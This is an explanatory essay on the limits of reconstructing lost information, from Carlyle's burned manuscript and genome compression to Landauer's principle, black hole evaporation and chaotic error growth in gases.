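# How Far Lost Genomes, Languages, Records and Minds Can Be Reconstructed

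## What it means to recover lost information

When a species dies out, a language loses its last speaker, an archive burns or a person dies, part of the information they held usually survives elsewhere. Related species carry some of the same genes, neighboring languages keep borrowed words, other authors quoted the lost books, and friends remember the person. Geneticists, linguists and historians use different methods to reconstruct what was lost from these remains, but all must judge whether the remains are enough to determine the original or only allow a good guess.

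A simple first case is the first volume of Thomas Carlyle's *French Revolution*. Early in 1835 the Scottish historian lent the only manuscript to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who left it lying out, and somebody took it for waste paper and burned it. *Days Like These* (Irvine, 1999) reprints the letter in which Carlyle told his brother that all but "some four tattered leaves" had gone, and five months' labor with them. Carlyle started over. In May he wrote to the American essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson, comparing the work to swimming in an element that grew thinner until it became a vacuum. In *Letters and Memorials of Jane Welsh Carlyle*, he later called it the "impossiblest-looking literary problem I ever had". By September he had a new volume. He thought its style was worse than the original's but its argument more compact, and his wife preferred the new version.

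Whether Carlyle got his book back depends on what counts as the book. If it is a particular sequence of words, he got back four leaves. If it is an account of certain events and a view of them, he got back most of it, because he remembered it. If any spirited history of the French Revolution in Carlyle's style would count, a skilled imitator could have written one without seeing any of the original.

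### Measuring what is missing

Information theory measures these differences in bits. A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Learning how a fair coin landed gives one bit, and learning which of eight equally likely people last held a manuscript gives three, because three yes-or-no questions can identify the person if each halves the number of candidates.

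Possibilities are rarely equally likely. Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify which of several possibilities is true, and for possibilities with probabilities *p* it equals the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*. Suppose a burned word could have been any of four, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if the four words were equally likely. These four probabilities are an example of a prior, which is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns to the possible pasts before looking at the evidence.

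The evidence consists of traces, which are things that exist now and whose state depends on the past event or object in question. Carlyle's four leaves were traces, and a binder's note of the page count would have been another. If 256 page counts had been equally likely, the note would have provided 8 bits of information about the volume but none of its text.

Mutual information measures how good a trace is. It is the average number of bits you learn about one thing by observing another. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, use a system that is always in state 0 or state 1. If it was in 0 in the past, it is in 0 now with probability 0.96; if it was in 1, it is in 1 now with probability 0.98. Finding a 0 now is therefore 48 times more likely if the past state was 0 than if it was 1 (0.96 against 0.02). If both past states were equally likely beforehand,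 the mutual information is about 0.81 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

Even when the trace is good, the conclusion still depends on the prior. Finding a 0 raises the probability of a past 0 to 98% if the prior was 50%, but only to about 4.6% if the prior was 0.1%.

Redundancy is the part of a message that a reader can predict from the rest, so a message can lose some of its text and still be understood. Anyone who reads English can fill the gap in "real_y". Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, measured redundancy in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by testing how well people could guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits. Shannon estimated that, with up to 100 letters of context, each character of ordinary literary English carries about one bit, which makes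 the text roughly 75% redundant. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the test with language models in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. Their estimates are within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context and keep decreasing slowly up to about 10,000, so text thousands of characters back still helps a little in predicting the next letter. Poems were harder to predict than web pages or encyclopedia articles.

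Redundancy repairs small scattered gaps far better than long ones, so a text that loses three quarters of its characters cannot always be recovered. A missing page of 2,000 characters contains roughly 2,000 bits of information that the preceding pages do not supply.

### How large the targets are

A book of 500,000 characters takes 4 million bits to store in the simplest way, at eight bits per character. At Shannon's rate of about one bit per character, it contains about half a million bits of information. Newer estimates are similar. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a language-model figure equivalent to roughly one bit per character, and *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives 0.77 for long prose from Project Gutenberg, a free library of older books, with punctuation and digits removed.

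A human genome has more than 3 billion base pairs (*On-Demand Indexing for Referential Compression of DNA Sequences*). DNA has four letters, so each pair takes 2 bits and the whole genome takes about 6 billion bits. *Data compression for sequencing data* describes a single genome in this form as almost incompressible. A genome can be stored in far fewer bits when other human genomes are available, because any two people share more than 99% of the sequence. The same review reports that Christley and colleagues stored James Watson's genome as a list of differences from a reference genome. With a database of known variants, the list took about 4 megabytes, or 32 million bits. In *GDC 2*, Deorowicz, Danek and Niemiec (2015) compressed 1,092 people's genomes together into about 700 megabytes, or about 5 million bits per person, including both the maternal and paternal copies.

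For a vocabulary the best available figure is an avowedly rough one. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, assumed that an English-speaking adult knows 40,000 words and idioms. They allowed 10 bits for the sound of each word. For its meaning they allowed 300 bits, by treating a meaning as a position in a space of 300 dimensions and counting one bit per dimension. With small additions for word frequency, speech sounds and grammar, the total is about 12.5 million bits, and their own bounds run from 0.8 million to 40 million. Grammar accounts for only about 700 bits of the total. (For everything a person remembers, they cite an older estimate of around a billion.)

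| Target | What the reader must already have | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|
| Book of 500,000 characters | A character code | 4 million |
| The same book | Fluent English | 500,000 |
| Human genome, one copy | The four-letter DNA alphabet | 6 billion |
| One person's genome | A reference genome and a list of common variants | 32 million |
| One person's genome, both copies | About a thousand other human genomes | 5 million |
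| Sounds of 40,000 words | The sound patterns of the language | 400,000 |
| Whole vocabulary, with meanings | A general capacity to learn language | 12.5 million |

The middle column matters as much as the right-hand one. Five million bits are enough to reconstruct one lost person's genome when many other human genomes have been sequenced, but they would recover very little of the genome of a species that had vanished along with all its relatives. Similarly, if a single book survived in an otherwise unrecorded language, it could supply at most 2.4 million bits, even if a decipherer could use every character at the full 4.75 bits. That is about a fifth of the table's estimate for a vocabulary, so most of the meanings will remain undetermined unless the decipherer can assume a good deal about what people everywhere have words for.

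### Recovery and plausible substitutes

Recovering lost information means using traces of it to reconstruct the particular content that was lost, to a stated accuracy. A plausible substitute fills the gap with something typical of its kind that isn't determined by any trace of the original. The two can look identical. Much of the careful work on telling them apart comes from imaging, where software rebuilds a picture from a blurred or incomplete measurement and sometimes invents details, which researchers call hallucinations.

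*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of invented detail in reconstructed images. Viewers can often spot visible glitches in the picture itself, but other details look reasonable on their own and contradict the original. The paper identifies this second kind by comparing the details with the original, which is impossible when the original no longer exists.

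A reconstruction can also be good overall and still contain false details. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of software that speeds up brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. Some artifacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans of the same patients showed no lesion there.

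Iagaru and colleagues trace such errors to the problem itself, so a better program would not remove them all. They call all the originals compatible with a given measurement the "feasible set". When the set contains two quite different originals, a method that picks one will be wrong whenever the truth was the other. Suppose a charred page gives the size of a crowd as "1_,000", with the second digit burned away. The feasible set is then the ten whole thousands from 10,000 to 19,000. An answer of 14,500 cannot be wrong by more than 4,500, while any other answer could be. That is accurate enough for a historian who needs the figure to within 5,000. A historian who needs the exact thousand lacks about 3.3 bits of information if all ten digits are equally likely, and filling the gap with "13,000" would only provide a substitute for the lost number, however natural it looked.

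The required accuracy has to be specified before asking whether the number can be recovered, because the answer differs for the two historians even though the leaf is the same. Iagaru and colleagues make the same point about medical images, where a feature may be too inexact for measurement but still useful for diagnosis.

Making a reconstruction look authentic can make it less accurate. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) define the "inherent uncertainty" of a restoration problem as the spread that remains in the original once the measurement is known, which no method can get below. They prove that a restoration statistically indistinguishable from genuine originals must carry at least twice that uncertainty. Their simplest example is one unknown number, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a noisy reading of it. If the noise also has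 variance 1, the best estimate is half the reading, and its error has variance 1/2. But such estimates cluster closer to zero than genuine values do. To make them look genuine, the restorer must add random variation, which raises the error variance to 1, the same as ignoring the reading and guessing zero every time.

Carlyle's second version reads like Carlyle throughout, but that is no evidence that any given sentence matches the burned first version. Readers could have checked this only for the text on the four surviving leaves.

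### Unread, scattered and indistinguishable

Some information counts as lost only because nobody has read it yet. Astronomers had recorded comets in 1531, 1607 and 1682 before Edmond Halley recognized that they were one comet returning. The French mathematician Laplace recounts in *Essay on probabilities* that Halley then predicted its next return for late 1758 or early 1759, and the comet came. The earlier observations had been available, but astronomers had lacked a law of motion to connect them. An unsequenced tissue sample and a legible inscription in an undeciphered script also hold information that no one has read yet.

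Other information still exists but has scattered beyond practical reach, like the text of Carlyle's burned manuscript. *Stimulated Emission of Radiation and the Black Hole Information Problem* (2023) points out that two different books burn slightly differently because the ink lies differently on their pages, and that this difference passes into the flames and smoke. In *Information Loss in Black Holes*, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote of a burned encyclopedia that "Information is not lost, if one keeps the smoke and the ashes", but added that it is difficult to read.

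In the worst case the accessible world no longer distinguishes the possible originals. Suppose someone throws two dice and writes down only that they came to 7. Six different throws give that total, so the note leaves 2.6 bits of the throw undetermined, and if no other trace is within reach those bits are gone. Physics has a grander example in the classical black hole. One with no spin or charge has no outward property except its mass, so two books of equal mass and different text would leave the same black hole behind. (Hawking came to think that real black holes, being quantum objects, do return the information in mangled form.)

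Originals are indistinguishable only if every accessible trace is the same for all of them, including traces that nobody has thought to examine. This makes it easy to mistake a scattered loss for an indistinguishable one. For example, a computer's memory cell reads zero after erasure whatever it held before, but erasure also releases heat into the surroundings, as Landauer's principle requires, and that heat is another possible trace.

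### Laplace's demon

People often call a thing unrecoverable when they mean that present methods cannot recover it. To ask whether any agent could, however capable, it helps to imagine an ideal one, and the usual example comes from Laplace. He imagined an intelligence, later named Laplace's demon, that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could analyze all this. For it, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely removed from this intelligence.

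Besides intelligence, the demon needs exact data about the present and knowledge of the true laws that connect present and past. Sober and Steel add that past and present states must correspond one-to-one, which determinism alone does not guarantee. The rule "halve the number and drop any remainder" is deterministic, but it sends both 6 and 7 to 3, so a demon that sees the 3 and knows the rule still cannot tell which number came before.

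Learning about the past does not require determinism either. The system with the 0.96 and 0.98 probabilities involves chance, so its present state cannot establish its past with certainty, but it is still strong evidence about that past. Such evidence weakens as the interval grows.

Laplace imagined a demon that could observe the whole universe, but real agents have only the traces they can reach. The useful test of what is recoverable is what a perfect reasoner could infer from those traces. It would read everything that is accessible but still unread, and with better instruments it could gather some of the information that has scattered. When several possible originals would have left the same accessible traces, it could list them and give each its correct probability, but it could not determine which was the true one. If ten dice fall unseen and leave no accessible trace, the reasoner's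 best guess at the sequence has about a one in 60 million chance of being right, the same as anyone else's.

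## Where information goes when an object is destroyed

As far as physicists know, no fundamental law loses information the way halving a number and dropping the remainder does. Two different states of an isolated system never become the same state. If that is right, the difference between two books survives a fire in the gas, ash and heat, where nobody keeps track of it.

### Why the fundamental laws preserve information

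In classical mechanics, the exact state of a system consists of the position and momentum of every particle. For a gas of N atoms, that takes 6N numbers, which physicists picture as one point in a 6N-dimensional space called phase space. Measurements can only narrow the state down to a region of this space. According to Liouville's theorem, the region may change shape over time, but its volume stays the same. Separate regions also stay separate, because the equations of motion trace each point back to only one point at any earlier time.

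Thermodynamic entropy nevertheless increases, because it is a coarser measure. It depends on how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can measure at large scale, such as volume, temperature and pressure. The philosopher of physics John Norton describes a gas rushing into an empty chamber in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025). The region of its possible states keeps its volume but stretches into thin tendrils that run through all the states the larger chamber allows. An observer who cannot make out the tendrils has to count the gaps between them too. If the space available to the gas doubles, its entropy rises by one bit per atom, or k ln 2 in thermodynamic units, because the observer no longer knows which half of the chamber each atom is in. The exact positions and velocities of all the atoms still imply that they came from one half, but measuring a few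 of them would not show it.

Quantum mechanics has an equivalent rule, called unitarity. Any change in an isolated system is reversible in principle, and perfectly distinguishable states remain so. As *Entropy budget for Hawking evaporation* (2017) notes, this keeps the system's von Neumann entropy, the quantum version of Shannon entropy, constant. The system's parts can still gain entropy by becoming correlated with one another.

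Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, observed this in two parallel clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms, each 49 micrometers long. They raised a barrier to stop atoms from tunneling between the clouds, then tracked the clouds for up to 65 milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment. The system's entropy rose although very little energy crossed the boundary. The largest contribution to the entropy production was the growing mutual information between the system and its environment. They could not measure every quantity directly, so they reconstructed the rest from how the measured ones changed. Viewed alone, the system would have looked increasingly disordered, because more and more of the information was in its correlations with the environment.

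Unitarity is a postulate, though a very successful one. In some theories, a quantum state physically collapses during a measurement, and this can permanently destroy information. No experiment has detected such a collapse.

### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that resetting a computer's memory must have an effect elsewhere, although the reset seems to destroy information by turning both 0 and 1 into 0. His IBM colleague Charles Bennett sets out the reasoning in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2003). The computer and its surroundings together obey reversible laws, so if the parts that hold the data lose entropy, the other parts or the surroundings must gain at least as much, usually as heat. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the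 temperature.

The number comes out of a box that the physicist Leo Szilard imagined in 1929. It contains a single gas molecule and sits in surroundings at temperature T. A partition divides it into equal halves, and the molecule's position stores a bit, with left for 0 and right for 1. The following procedure resets the bit to 0 without anyone looking inside:

1. Pull out the partition, so that the molecule can roam the whole volume V. This takes no work and releases no heat.
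2. Slowly push in a piston from the right until the molecule has only the left half.
3. Put the partition back and withdraw the piston.

One molecule in a volume *v* exerts an average pressure of kT/*v*. The work done in the second step is therefore the integral of kT/*v* from V/2 to V, which is kT ln 2. The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all of the work passes into the surroundings as heat. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, it comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a terabyte at this rate would take 23 billionths of a joule, far less than real computers use.

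The box releases the same average heat whichever side the molecule started on, so the amount of heat does not reveal the erased bit. If any trace of the bit survives, it is in the detailed motion of the surroundings.

Bennett points out that erasing one of two copies known to be identical is logically reversible, because the remaining copy determines what the other one was. In principle, this erasure need not release any heat. Landauer's principle sets a minimum heat release only for erasing the last copy held in the memory.

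### Experiments on single bits

For about fifty years nobody could test the principle because the heat is so small. The first test, in 2012, used a microscopic bead that laser light held in one of two positions. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) recounts that the average heat approached Landauer's bound as the experimenters erased the bit more slowly. The setup did not always erase the bit completely, so the result needed a correction.

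Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, got rid of the correction. They photographed a 200-nanometer fluorescent particle in water and adjusted the voltages around it every 10 milliseconds, so that it moved as if in a landscape with two valleys 5 micrometers apart. The valley the particle was in represented one bit. To erase the bit, they lowered the ridge between the valleys, tilted the landscape toward one of them, raised the ridge and removed the tilt. They calculated the work from the particle's path. The average work, extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, close to the minimum of 0.693 kT predicted by Landauer's principle. In a control run they left out the tilt, so the particle ended in either valley at random and the number of possible states did not shrink. The average work was then 0.05 ± 0.03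 kT. Single erasures sometimes took less work than the predicted minimum, which applies only to the average.

The newest test uses a tiny vibrating cantilever in air. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) simulated erasures of different lengths and ran about 2,000 of them in the laboratory. For slow erasures, the simulated work was kT ln 2 plus an amount inversely proportional to the time taken. By their fit, an erasure lasting 10 oscillations of the cantilever takes about 1.1 kT of work, and one lasting 20 takes about 0.8 kT. The limit for infinitely slow erasure is 0.63 ± 0.1 kT, which agrees with kT ln 2. When erasure takes less than about two oscillations, the heat has no time to escape, so the cantilever warms up and the standard procedure often leaves the bit in the wrong state. Barros and colleagues used machine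 learning to find procedures that failed in at most about 1% of fast erasures.

Another experiment on a cantilever appeared to beat the bound. In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026), Dago and Bellon report erasing bits with an average of 0.54 kT of work, or 78% of the minimum. They delayed the electronic switch between the two valleys until the cantilever was slightly past the midpoint. Each delayed switch took a little energy out of the cantilever, which cooled it. But to delay the switch correctly, the circuit has to store which valley the cantilever was last in. With a long enough delay, the measured work would fall to zero, but the whole bit would be stored in the circuit, and erasing it there would take the usual amount of work. Dago and Bellon conclude that the bound still holds.

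The figure of kT ln 2 also depends on 0 and 1 occupying equal volumes of phase space. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment with unequal volumes in which the average work was lower.

### The dispute over a general proof

These experiments cover only a few ways of erasing a bit, while Landauer's principle is supposed to apply to every way. Norton (2005), in *Eaters of the lotus*, argued that nobody had proved it. In Szilard's box, the entropy comes from removing the partition, which lets the molecule spread. Before that, the molecule is in one half, even if nobody knows which, so a reset only has to move it from one region of phase space to another of the same size. The usual proofs treat a bit of unknown value as though its molecule could already move through the whole box, which Norton considered a plain mistake. He also found no proof that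 every possible method must include a wasteful free expansion.

Bennett had already answered one version of the objection. Norton and the philosopher John Earman had described a device that runs one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. Neither program erases anything. Bennett replied that both programs end by returning to the same first instruction. Two different histories then lead to one state, and this merging releases as much heat as an explicit erasure. He accepted that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law of thermodynamics, but thought it still useful for explaining where the heat arises.

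*Landauer Defended* (Ladyman and Robertson, 2013) summarizes a less direct proof that James Ladyman and colleagues tried in 2007. An experimenter puts a partition into a one-molecule box, records in a separate memory which side the molecule is on, and uses the record to attach a piston on the empty side. The molecule pushes the piston out, turning kT ln 2 of heat into work, and the experimenter then resets the memory. The second law forbids a cycle whose only effect is to turn heat into work, so the reset must turn some work back into heat.

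Norton objected in *Waiting for Landauer* (2011) that the steps this proof allows are enough to break the second law. If a device can detect a molecule's position and act on the result without increasing total entropy, it can also check the memory itself and, on finding a 1, slide the molecule over to 0, which would erase the memory without increasing total entropy. Ladyman and Robertson answered that a bit cannot control an operation on itself. The record that triggers the slide must be physically separate from the molecule that slides, so the record survives and still needs erasing. In *Author's Reply to Landauer Defended* (2013), Norton called it irrelevant whether his step counted as a "controlled operation", and said that random thermal motion would ruin such processes anyway.

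Ladyman and Robertson seem to have the better of the exchange about self-control, because an erasure meant to create no entropy must not leave a record behind. Norton's point about thermal motion is harder to dismiss. A process at the scale of single molecules can always reverse. To make completion 20 times as likely as reversal, it must create k ln 20 of entropy, about 3k, whereas Landauer's minimum is 0.69k. *Shakin' All Over* (2020), by the philosopher Wayne Myrvold, proves Landauer's bound without assuming perfectly reversible processes, and his *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound* (2024) gives a simpler version of the proof. In *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"*, Myrvold and Norton (2023) agree that their results are compatible, since Norton counts the entropy created by the machinery that drives the erasure and Myrvold leaves it out.

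By 2025 Norton himself accepted a minimum dissipation for what he calls strong erasure, which leaves the surroundings in the same large-scale state whatever the bit was. He finds no such minimum for weak erasure, where the surroundings may end up different. His example is turning Szilard's box through ninety degrees. If only the molecule's horizontal position counts as the memory, left and right have both become "middle", and the old bit has moved to the molecule's vertical position, top or bottom.

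The outcome of this dispute matters little to whether erased information can be recovered. Norton relies on Liouville's theorem as much as his opponents do, and in his account of strong erasure the states that came from 0 and from 1 remain distinct, though finely interleaved in a region that looks uniform from outside. The outcome does affect what can be inferred from heat. If weak erasure can happen without releasing heat, a cool memory chip may no longer hold its data. Estimates of the energy needed for a recovery would also change, because Norton's energy figures are several times Landauer's.

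### The burned book

Burning a kilogram of paper releases about 17 million joules. When that heat spreads into surroundings at 300 K, it raises their entropy by 17 million divided by 300, or about 57,000 joules per kelvin. One bit of entropy is k ln 2, or 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, so the increase is about 6 × 10²⁷ bits. A book of that weight might have a million characters, and at Shannon's rate of about one bit per character, its text holds about a million bits. The fire has therefore created about 6 × 10²¹ bits of uncertainty about the exact state of the air, the ash and the walls for every bit of text.

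In *On burning a lump of coal*, Alonso-Serrano and Visser (2015) calculate that something burning in an idealized furnace gives off an average of 3.9 bits of entropy per photon, with a spread of 2.5. If all 17 million joules left as thermal radiation at 300 K, about 1.5 × 10²⁷ photons would carry the entropy, and the total would again be 6 × 10²⁷ bits. A flame is hotter and emits fewer photons, each with more energy. The entropy arises because the calculation treats each photon separately. Assuming unitarity, the missing information is in the correlations among the photons, so a detector that logged them one at a time and kept only their colors would not record any of the text.

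An agent recording all 6 × 10²⁷ bits would need an empty memory of that size, equal to about 740 trillion one-terabyte drives. Resetting that memory at 300 K takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, or 17 million joules in total, about the energy in half a liter of gasoline. This total matches the earlier figure because both use the same conversion, kT ln 2 of heat for each bit. If resetting each bit took one step at Norton's 20-to-1 odds, the total would be about 73 million joules, the energy in a little over two liters of gasoline.

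Energy alone therefore does not rule out recovering the text. The agent would still have to reach everything the fire affected and measure every relevant detail precisely enough.

### What puts the text out of reach

Heat radiation leaves a fire at the speed of light, so nothing can overtake it. If light from the fire that burned Carlyle's manuscript in 1835 escaped through a window and hit nothing on the way, it is now about 191 light-years from Earth. The remaining heat warmed the walls and the air, and the planet has since radiated it into space as infrared. Anyone who wanted this evidence would have had to surround the fire with detectors before it started.

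The gas is easier to catch but hard to measure precisely enough to work backward from. A kilogram of paper burns to about 4 × 10²⁵ molecules of carbon dioxide and water vapor, each of which collides with the surrounding air billions of times a second. Small measurement errors grow with each collision traced backward.

Even an almost complete set of measurements may be useless. Cryptographers rely on this in the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length. If the message is 1011 and the key is 0110, flipping each digit of the message where the key has a 1 gives 1101. Without the key, 1101 is equally compatible with all sixteen possible messages, and the key alone is only random digits. The message can be recovered only by combining the two strings, so it is completely lost if either one is destroyed.

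Samuel Braunstein and Arun Pati proved in *Quantum information cannot be completely hidden in correlations* that quantum states cannot be hidden in quite this way, a result known as the no-hiding theorem. If a process removes every trace of an unknown quantum state from an object, the state must have passed entirely into the environment. *Demonstration of the No-Hiding Theorem on the 5 Qubit IBM Quantum Computer* (2017) explains that somebody who held the whole environment could therefore, in principle, recover the state without the object.

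This helps less with recovering a burned book than it might seem, partly because nobody can collect the whole environment. A text is also ordinary information rather than an unknown quantum state, and ordinary information can be hidden in correlations between systems, even in quantum mechanics. A reader might therefore need both the smoke and the ashes. Real fires often leave much more to work with, and people have read scrolls that were charred but not consumed.

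An object's surroundings also pick up information about it when nothing is burning. In *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History* (1997), the physicist James Hartle considers a millimeter-sized grain of dust deep in intergalactic space. Even there, about 10¹¹ photons left over from the early universe bounce off it every second. If the grain were in a quantum combination of two places a millimeter apart, within about a nanosecond the photons would carry off enough information to tell the two places apart. This process, called decoherence, is why nobody sees the two possibilities interfere. To restore the original combination, someone would have to collect all the scattered photons, but anyone who had not prepared in advance could not catch them because they left at the speed of light.

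Hartle was writing about delicate quantum phases, and text is far more robust. Light reflecting off an open page carries away many copies of the text, each enough to read it by itself. A camera in the room could have recorded the page using a tiny fraction of that light. The light that nobody recorded is now as far away as the light from the fire.

### Why the present does not fix the past

Hartle shows that in quantum mechanics, an observer's present state and the laws of physics are not enough to determine the past. Laplace had assumed that a complete description of the present, together with the laws, would be. Suppose an atom starts with its spin pointing either left or right, stays undisturbed, and is then measured and found pointing up. The measurement can give "up" from either starting direction, and the atom's present state is then the same in both cases. A calculation that runs backward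 from "up" alone gives left and right equal odds, even though the spin had a definite direction just before the measurement.

The mathematics shows where the asymmetry comes from. Let Ψ be the initial quantum state, and let P be an operation that keeps only the part of a state in which some event happens. Hartle's probability for a past event, given present data, is

‖P(data) P(past) Ψ‖² / ‖P(data) Ψ‖²

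For a future event, the numerator is instead ‖P(future) P(data) Ψ‖². The initial state Ψ appears there only in P(data) Ψ, which is the present state once normalized, so predicting the future requires only the present state. In the formula for the past, P(past) acts on Ψ directly, so the calculation requires a theory of the initial state.

This does not conflict with unitarity. The full quantum state of the universe would determine all its earlier states, but an observer has only the part that matches the data. The rest includes outcomes the observer did not see, such as the atom's spin pointing down. The initial state belongs to the prior, and no amount of present evidence makes it unnecessary. Hartle notes that claiming total ignorance of the initial state would amount to assuming that the universe began at infinite temperature, which observations rule out.

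The problem is much milder in everyday cases. Astronomers can work out where the planets used to be from where they are now, because noise and friction barely affect their orbits. The early universe also had low entropy, which in Hartle's account is why the present contains so many more records of the past than of the future. An impact crater and the ink on a page both formed through processes that increased entropy, so they can only be records of earlier events.

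### Black holes

A black hole is the extreme case of destruction because nothing that falls in can cross back out. Black holes do slowly evaporate, however, by giving off Hawking radiation. In Hawking's original calculation, this radiation carries no trace of what fell in, so the text of a book that fell into a black hole would be lost once the hole evaporated. This would violate unitarity, the principle in quantum mechanics that information is never destroyed.

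One hope was that the text might be stored in correlations between the featureless radiation and the interior of the hole, like a message encrypted with a one-time pad. Braunstein and Pati used their theorem to rule this out for quantum states, which made the puzzle worse. *Black Holes* (2017), a review of the problem, suggests that correlations among three parts rather than two might still store the information. Others deny that there is much of a puzzle. *Entropy/information flux in Hawking radiation* (2015) argues that if unitarity holds and the hole evaporates completely, the process is "no worse than burning a lump of coal".

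If the information does come out, it may do so soon after falling in. Patrick Hayden and John Preskill showed this in *Black holes as mirrors* (2007), assuming that a black hole thoroughly scrambles whatever falls into it. In their example, someone has collected all the radiation from a black hole more than halfway through its evaporation, and a diary of *k* quantum bits then falls in. The hole scrambles the diary, which would take milliseconds if the hole had the mass of the Sun. After that, the collector needs only slightly more than *k* further quantum bits of radiation to reconstruct the diary.

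Even if the radiation contains the information, reading it may be impractical. Daniel Harlow and Hayden argued in *Quantum computation vs. firewalls* (2013) that the time a quantum computer needs to decode the radiation generally grows exponentially with the black hole's entropy. The hole's lifetime grows far more slowly. A black hole with the Sun's mass has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ bits and evaporates in some 10⁶⁷ years, but decoding its radiation would take a number of steps with more than 10⁷⁶ digits. The argument depends on the unproved assumption that quantum computers cannot solve certain problems quickly, which most specialists find plausible.

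Decoding is hard because the decoder has the radiation but not the black hole, and the two are still correlated. Someone who had both and knew the exact laws of physics could reverse the whole evolution in about as many steps as it originally took.

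## When a physical process can be run backwards

Someone who had collected everything left of a destroyed object and knew the exact laws of physics would still have to measure the remains, and every measurement has some error. How far back they could calculate depends on how much that error grows during the calculation. In some systems it stays about the same size, while in others it doubles repeatedly until the calculated past is no better than a guess.

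### The price of each step back

In an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculated how errors grow in pinball. Each time the ball hits a round disk, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold, because the curved surface sends slightly different paths off at quite different angles. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Ignoring friction, errors grow the same way when the motion is reversed, because the geometry is the same. To work out where the ball was 12 bounces ago, we would therefore need to know its current position to within about the width of an atom.

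The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the rate at which such small differences grow. If two states of a system differ by δ₀, then after a time *t* they differ by about

δ(*t*) = δ₀ e^(λ*t*)

The exponent is a long-run average, and over a short stretch the difference can grow faster or even shrink. A bounded system with a positive exponent is chaotic. To work out its state a time *t* ago to a given precision, you need to measure its present state to λ*t*/ln 2 more bits than that. The number of extra bits is proportional to *t*, and in pinball it is 2.3 per bounce.

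Without friction, errors grow at the same rate whether a calculation runs forward or backward in time. Givental (2026) explains in *Indeterminism and Classical Mechanics* that for every direction in phase space along which differences stretch, there is another along which they shrink equally fast. When the calculation runs backward, the shrinking direction becomes the stretching one.

He also simulated a ball, treated as a point, on a frictionless square table 4 meters wide with a round post of radius 1 meter in the middle. He then reran the simulation with the post 10⁻³⁵ meters larger. Physicists suspect that distance has no meaning below about that scale. The two paths visibly separated between the 29th and 30th bounces off the post. At 20 meters per second, the ball took less than 9 seconds to get that far.

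### Ten nanoseconds of air

Errors grow much faster in air than on a billiard table. An air molecule is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters wide, flies about 10⁻⁷ meters between collisions, and collides about 5 billion times a second. If the point where two molecules touch is off by a small distance δ, the angle of the rebound is off by about δ divided by the molecule's width. By the next collision, the molecule's position is off by about 300δ. Givental thinks the typical growth is several times smaller, since many flights are shorter than average. Schwartz (2021), in *Lecture 3* of a Harvard course on statistical mechanics, uses rounder numbers and gets a factor of about 1,000.

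Suppose the error grows 200-fold per collision, and someone has measured the gas to one part in 10¹⁰⁰, far more precisely than any instrument can. That is about 332 bits of precision for each coordinate. Each collision uses up 7.6 bits, so none are left after 44 collisions, or 9 nanoseconds. The exact growth factor makes little difference, since the precision lasts for 100 collisions (20 nanoseconds) with tenfold growth and 34 collisions (7 nanoseconds) with Schwartz's thousandfold growth. Calculating one full second back at 200-fold growth would take about 38 billion bits, or nearly 5 gigabytes, for each coordinate of each molecule.

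The calculation would also have to include everything that pulls on the gas. Schwartz estimates that the gravity of a flea flapping its wings on the far side of the universe would change a molecule's first rebound by an angle of about 10⁻⁹⁷. After 33 collisions the molecule would be on a completely different path.

Quantum mechanics does not allow molecules to start with exact positions and speeds. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) calculated the smallest uncertainty it allows in how one molecule of air is aimed at the next. This uncertainty is about 3 nanometers, nearly 20 times the molecule's radius, so even before the first collision it is unsettled which molecule will be hit. For billiard balls, quantum uncertainty grows to the size of a ball after about 8 collisions, and for bumper cars it grows to the size of a car after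 about 25. Running the air backward would therefore require its quantum state instead of a list of positions and speeds.

Givental's calculations support the claim that the present positions and speeds of the molecules do not determine the past. They do not support his stronger conclusion that the past itself is not definite. A photograph taken a minute ago would still be good evidence of where a puff of smoke was then.

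If every molecule in a gas that has spread out from one corner reversed its motion at once, the gas would in principle gather there again. *Collapses and Avoiding Wave Function Spreading* (2014) argues that the amplified errors would prevent this. Computer simulations run into the same problem. *How does the evolution become irreversible?* describes a simulated gas whose program keeps 15 digits of each number and discards the rest. Reversing it fails after an average of about two collisions per particle.

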